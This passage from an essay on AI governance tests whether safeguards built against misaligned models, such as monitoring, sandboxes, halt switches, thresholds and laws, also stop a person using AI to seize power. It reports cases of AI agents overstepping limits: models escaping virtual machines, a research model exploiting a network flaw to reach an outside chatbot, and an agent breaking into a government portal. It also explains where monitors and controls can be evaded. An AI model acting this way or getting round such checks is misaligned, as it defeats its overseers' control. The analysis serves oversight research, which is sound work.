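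Written rules also do not help until a model has learned them. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* notes that models in development may not have completed their safety and alignment training. An employee with access to research models could take her request to one still in development.

### Refusals and monitoring

Even finished models do not reliably refuse requests to take power from somebody else. Those in *PowerBench* refused fewer than a quarter of such requests. Developers therefore also monitor what models do.

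OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's internal monitoring system. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass anything worrying to more capable automated investigators, which look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. For the most serious alerts, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. In August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing cost of running the models it covered. By November, the company was monitoring every internal use of its strongest models that involved tools.

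The title of OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) indicates that the company expects the problem to start with the model. A model that faithfully does what an authorised employee asks is not obviously misaligned, so there would be no reason for the monitor to flag the board paper. It might flag the search of staff messages, unless the employee's job allows her to read them. It might also flag the permissions change as an attempt to defeat a safeguard. The monitor could therefore catch her only because of her methods, and miss a rival who took over using only the access he already had.

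Another check depends even more on an honest user. OpenAI generally requires staff who use its Codex agent to turn on Auto-Review, which identifies actions that look risky and refers them back to the user. This helps when an agent is about to delete the wrong files, but a user who wants the risky action can approve it.

The monitoring system could still be useful against people. It already covers the employee's conversations, so OpenAI could have it also look for attempts to gain illegitimate control, and send those alerts to someone outside her chain of command. The company's investigators also look across accounts for outside customers who misuse released models, so they might notice a plan split into harmless-looking parts. They look for cyberattacks, biological weapons, copying of the models and misbehaviour by the models themselves, but not for attempts to take power.

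### Containment and the off-switch

OpenAI now trains its strongest models without an internet connection. Sandboxes limit what each program can access, virtual machines separate it further from the underlying computer, and a network boundary cuts the cluster off from the outside. The company looks for gaps using its own strongest models, which have found ways to escape virtual machines and reach the internet.

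These barriers don't restrain the employee, who is already outside them. She may not need to work around them, because staff start using a model outside the sandbox before its public release. The model can then reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI calls this move a major change in risk and relies more on alignment and monitoring from then on.

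Some of the same work does restrict people. In August, OpenAI said it was reducing standing privileges, which are permissions people hold all the time instead of requesting when needed. If the employee had to request the right to edit the approval list, someone might refuse, and there would at least be a record of her request.

The company also has a central off-switch. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that tracks every research job and can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the system fails, or somebody disables or tampers with it, it refuses all requests from the jobs it covers, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026). The employee therefore couldn't keep her job running by sabotaging the switch.

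She could keep it running by being the person who decides whether to stop it, or by persuading that person. The 35 seconds start only after that decision. On 20 September, a research model exploited a faulty network setting to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the company didn't stop the job until about two and a half hours after the check began. A faster switch shortens only the last step.

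Stopping the model also doesn't stop the employee, who would keep the board paper and any secrets the model had already found. A switch that can halt every research job is worth capturing, because whoever controls it could shut down the AI that a rival or an internal investigator was using.

### Thresholds and safety cases

Developers also set capability thresholds, which require more precautions once a model can do certain dangerous things. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. A model reaches the "High" level if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could open new ones. The High level suits human-AI teams because it applies whether the harmful aim comes from a person or a model.

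The Critical level, at least as OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains it, fits AI-assisted people less well. Astra reached that level for cybersecurity because, with the right tools and access, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". A model that needed constant guidance might not reach the Critical level, even if five skilled people using it could break into the same systems.

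Help with seizing power is not one of the tracked areas. Under OpenAI's criteria, a tracked risk should be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. An entrenched takeover would probably meet all of these except measurability, and tests such as *PowerBench* have begun to make it more measurable. The framework leaves persuasion to other policies, including limits on political campaigning, so it barely applies to the employee's paper for the board.

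The bigger weakness is that the employee may be one of the leaders who judge whether the precautions against her are adequate. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leaders can approve or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the process. Leaders also decide who does the assessing. In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, but the company says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

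Safety cases look easier to adapt. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls them an "aspirational north star" but says companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any major reinforcement learning run. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operations and investigations of misalignment.

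A safety case could also include a claim about people, for example that no single employee can change a model's training without a second person knowing. The company could test this by asking a trusted senior employee to try making such a change secretly. At present, people get much less attention than models. A report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes its members' safeguards for models and systems but leaves out organisational security, governance and safety culture, which would include controls on senior employees.

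### What European and Californian law covers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, override it, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. These duties were to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them by up to 16 months.

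The article covers foreseeable misuse as well as malfunctions, but it treats the human overseer as the remedy for both. A corrupt overseer could meet every requirement by understanding the system and being able to stop it, but could still choose not to stop it.

Article 14 might not apply to the employee, because it covers high-risk uses such as hiring, credit, policing and elections, and a private conversation about boardroom strategy would probably fall outside them. The Act also exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, which leaves out the president with a loyal army. Article 14 does guard against a single bad overseer in one case. When a system identifies someone at a distance from their face or other physical features, two people must generally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it.

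California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with revenue above $500 million that train the largest models, according to the news site TensorFeed. They must publish how they manage catastrophic risk and report serious safety incidents to the state. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

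SB 53 also limits what can cause a catastrophic risk. Help with making biological, chemical or nuclear weapons counts, and so does a model escaping control. Cyberattacks, extortion and theft count only if the AI carries them out with no meaningful human oversight. The employee would be directing the blackmail herself, so the law would not treat it as a catastrophic risk, however much power she gained. Article 14 treats this kind of human involvement as a safeguard.

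The law requires large developers to address risks from their own use of models, but it singles out models that circumvent oversight. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies, follows the same approach, covering publicly released models but internal ones only in some cases involving circumvention.

A colleague who noticed the plot would get limited help. SB 53 protects staff responsible for safety who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act, but an attempt to take over the company might be neither. OpenAI's incident plan lets employees raise safety problems, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, but OpenAI's leaders control what happens next.

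### How well people check an AI's work

Article 14 assumes that a well-informed person can catch an AI's mistakes. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested this on people who knew that a model was usually right but not always. In one study, 192 people answered hard two-choice questions that GPT-4 got right 75 per cent of the time. They could discuss each question with the model, and half first read its arguments for both answers. In a second study, people checked GPT-4's long answers by searching online, and half also had its guidance on how to check them.

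Neither method gave an overall advantage, but reading both arguments made people more accurate when the model was wrong. In the second study, both groups became more confident in the model's answers after doing their own research, even when the answers were wrong. An official who has checked an AI's advice may therefore defend a mistake more firmly than one who has not.

A review method can catch more errors without improving overall accuracy. Suppose a model gets 25 of 100 answers wrong, and a new method makes reviewers reject five more of the wrong answers but also five more of the right ones. Their accuracy stays the same, but the method would be well worth using to review a change to who controls a model's training, because a missed error there does far more harm than a delay.

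Recchia and colleagues also re-analysed an earlier, more optimistic experiment and found that people had probably done well partly because they knew things the model didn't. This advantage shrinks as models improve, and GPT-4 dates from 2023. Researchers have also measured losses when people work with stronger AI. Human review is therefore likely to become a weaker check on mistakes, though it might remain a useful check on aims. A reviewer who can't follow the technical details may still ask why one employee needs sole control of training.

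These experiments can't show how often reviewers would ask, because every reviewer was trying to find the right answer and none had to reject a request from their own boss.

### The White House commitments

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Each company agreed to adopt "robust internal controls", hire an independent outside auditor to assess them, set up a committee of its own board to read the reports, and appoint a team to prevent unintended intrusions by its models (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

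Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the controls should monitor models' capabilities and alignment and keep the models from hacking. These controls treat the model as the main source of danger. Earlier White House commitments, from 2023, paid more attention to staff. Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023) describes their safeguards against insider threats.

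*The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) points out that no public authority receives the auditors' reports. The signatories also announced no way to enforce the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people might watch over the industry, but he did not define its membership or powers. The companies are planning a standards body for early 2027 that would decide, among other things, how they report incidents.

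A board committee with an honest auditor could restrain an employee who had not yet won over the board. But if the employee blackmailed two directors, she might control the committee that reads the auditor's report. A chief executive who already dominated the board would have little to fear from the committee.

OpenAI's record gives another reason to want outside readers, since a company that is slow to report its AI's misconduct is unlikely to report its leaders' misconduct any faster. Görgen reports that OpenAI learned in August that one of its agents had broken into Australia's public health insurance portal, but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September. It then left the incident off a list it published.

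The government's reviews of frontier models are also hard to check. In August, the White House said it would not publish the framework it uses (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to release it and objected to a confidential process that gives the federal government priority access. Secrecy may keep useful details from attackers, but it also makes it hard for Congress to tell whether the executive branch is checking the models for everyone's safety or gaining an advantage for itself.

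### Measures aimed at people

Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI companies enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share their strongest systems with several parties. They also recommend that governments set principles for their own use of AI, supervise developers more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Unlike most of the safeguards above, these measures are designed around the possibility that the person in charge of the AI may misuse it.

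Published rules for legitimate use are the simplest safeguard. Davidson and colleagues suggest separate rules for military, cyber and AI research work, and for general strategy. A company could forbid anyone to use its models to read colleagues' private messages or to change who controls training. Colleagues could then recognize violations, and the model would have a definite rule to apply. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) states a belief that control of AI should not be concentrated in the hands of a few, but this is not a rule that an employee could break.

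Enforcing rules requires a record of who did what. Engineers can make a log tamper-resistant by giving each entry a code computed from its own contents and the previous entry's code. Altering an old entry changes every later code, so anyone who holds a copy of the latest code can detect the change. That copy has to be kept where the employee can't reach it, perhaps by an auditor or a court. The log still wouldn't record anything she did with a copy of the model on another computer.

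A company can also require several people to approve dangerous changes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each approver would independently stop the permissions change 60 per cent of the time. One approver would let it through 40 per cent of the time, but three would let it through only 6.4 per cent. If all three report to the employee, or ask the same AI for advice, the chance that it gets through may be close to 40 per cent. Extra approvers also slow legitimate work. If each wrongly blocks 5 per cent of good requests, three will block about 14 per cent, so a company would want to reserve the procedure for a few decisions.

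Outsiders have to do the audits for secret loyalties, because a company's own auditors answer to the people most able to plant one. Outsiders can also find things a company misses, as when researchers at the independent laboratory Transluce discovered that OpenAI's agents had accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and the securities regulator. A well-hidden loyalty would be much harder to find, as tests on models with planted loyalties have shown. Auditors would need access to the training records as well as the model, and the right to audit again after the company's leadership changes.

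Courts and legislatures need access to the records, so that a judge hearing a dispute over control of the company could order it to produce the logs. They also need AI about as good as the executive branch's or the company's, or they will struggle to understand those records. This would reduce the advantage of exclusive access, but it would not give a court any power over a president who ignored its rulings.

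The most ambitious proposal is law-following AI. The legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and others argue that developers should design agents to obey a broad set of laws even when their users tell them not to. Such a model would refuse the blackmail search and write the board paper. It might make the permissions change, since a company can lawfully give one person sole control of training unless its own rules or the law forbid it. This safeguard therefore depends on what the law covers, and few laws yet govern who may control an AI company's models.

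A model can refuse an order without resisting correction. It could decline the blackmail search and still let the company switch it off or retrain it, which avoids creating an AI that fights its overseers. But the employee could then retrain it to comply unless retraining also needed someone else's approval, so these measures work much better together than separately.

### Objections

Monitoring people for signs of a power grab would mean reading a lot of innocent conversations. Suppose a company's staff have a million conversations with its models each week, and one of those conversations is part of a plot. A detector that wrongly flags one innocent conversation in 1,000 would produce about 1,000 false alarms each week. Four people could review these at ten minutes each, so the workload is manageable. The loss of privacy is more serious. Logs kept to catch plotters would also include conversations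 in which staff ask an AI whether to report their boss, and the boss might be able to read them.

The company can reduce this danger by encrypting the logs so that opening one requires a specific reason and two keys, one held by the company and the other by an outside body. Neither leaders nor regulators could browse staff conversations on their own. But automated monitors would still have to scan everything, and someone would have to decide what they flag. Sealed logs seem a reasonable compromise for the few people who can change a model's training or permissions, but hard to justify for everyone who uses a chatbot.

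A second objection is that some laws are unjust. An AI that always followed the law might help a dictatorship persecute its critics, and models already refuse requests for political criticism more often when they concern restrictive jurisdictions. Supporters can reply that a model could refuse unlawful orders without carrying out every lawful one, so it could also refuse to help with persecution. That is right, but it makes the law less appealing as a standard, because someone has to decide which lawful orders are too unjust to follow.

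Leaders can also change the law or appoint the judges who interpret it. Law-following AI would therefore be most useful against a sudden coup that breaks clear rules, and less useful against a leader who legally dismantles those rules over several years.

If AI systems refuse some orders, the companies that train them decide which ones, and may decide in their own favour. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) listed protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among its goals. Any business would want that, but it means the company writing the rules has interests of its own. A government could fairly object, as Thayer did in the dispute over Claude, that nobody elected these companies.

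The usual reply is that developers already have this power, since they have to train their models to behave in some way. Developers would limit it by publishing the rules and letting outsiders check that they also apply to the developers' own staff, and buyers would limit it by using several suppliers. Legislatures could go further and write the most important prohibitions themselves. None of these measures helps much if a government and its main supplier want the same illegitimate thing. In that case, the remaining checks are courts, legislatures, other suppliers and the staff of both organisations.

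The table rates how well each safeguard would carry over from an AI acting alone to a person using AI. "Fully" means it would work about equally well in both cases.

| Safeguard | If a user has the harmful aim | If an overseer has it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written rules and training | Partly | Partly | Overseers can rewrite the rules or retrain the model |
| Refusals | Partly | Not at all | Overseers can use a version that refuses less |
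| Monitoring | Partly | Not at all, if they receive the alerts | It looks for misbehaving models |
| Containment | Not at all, apart from limits on permissions | Not at all | The person is already outside |
| Halt systems | Partly | Not at all | They stop the AI but not the person |
| Capability thresholds | Partly | Not at all | They don't cover seizing power, and leaders make the final decision |
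| Safety cases | Partly | Partly, if outsiders review them | Current guidelines concentrate on models |
| Article 14 | Partly | Not at all | It relies on an honest overseer |
| SB 53 | Partly | Partly | Extortion and theft directed by a person don't count as catastrophic risks |
| White House commitments | Partly | Not at all, if they control the board | No public authority receives the reports |
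| Tamper-resistant logs | Fully | Partly | Someone can run a model elsewhere |
| Approval by several parties | Fully | Partly | Approvers may answer to the same person |
| Outside audits for secret loyalty | Fully | Partly | Hidden loyalties are hard to find |
| Access for courts and legislatures | Partly | Partly | Leaders may ignore them |
| Law-following AI | Partly | Partly | Leaders can change the law or retrain the model |
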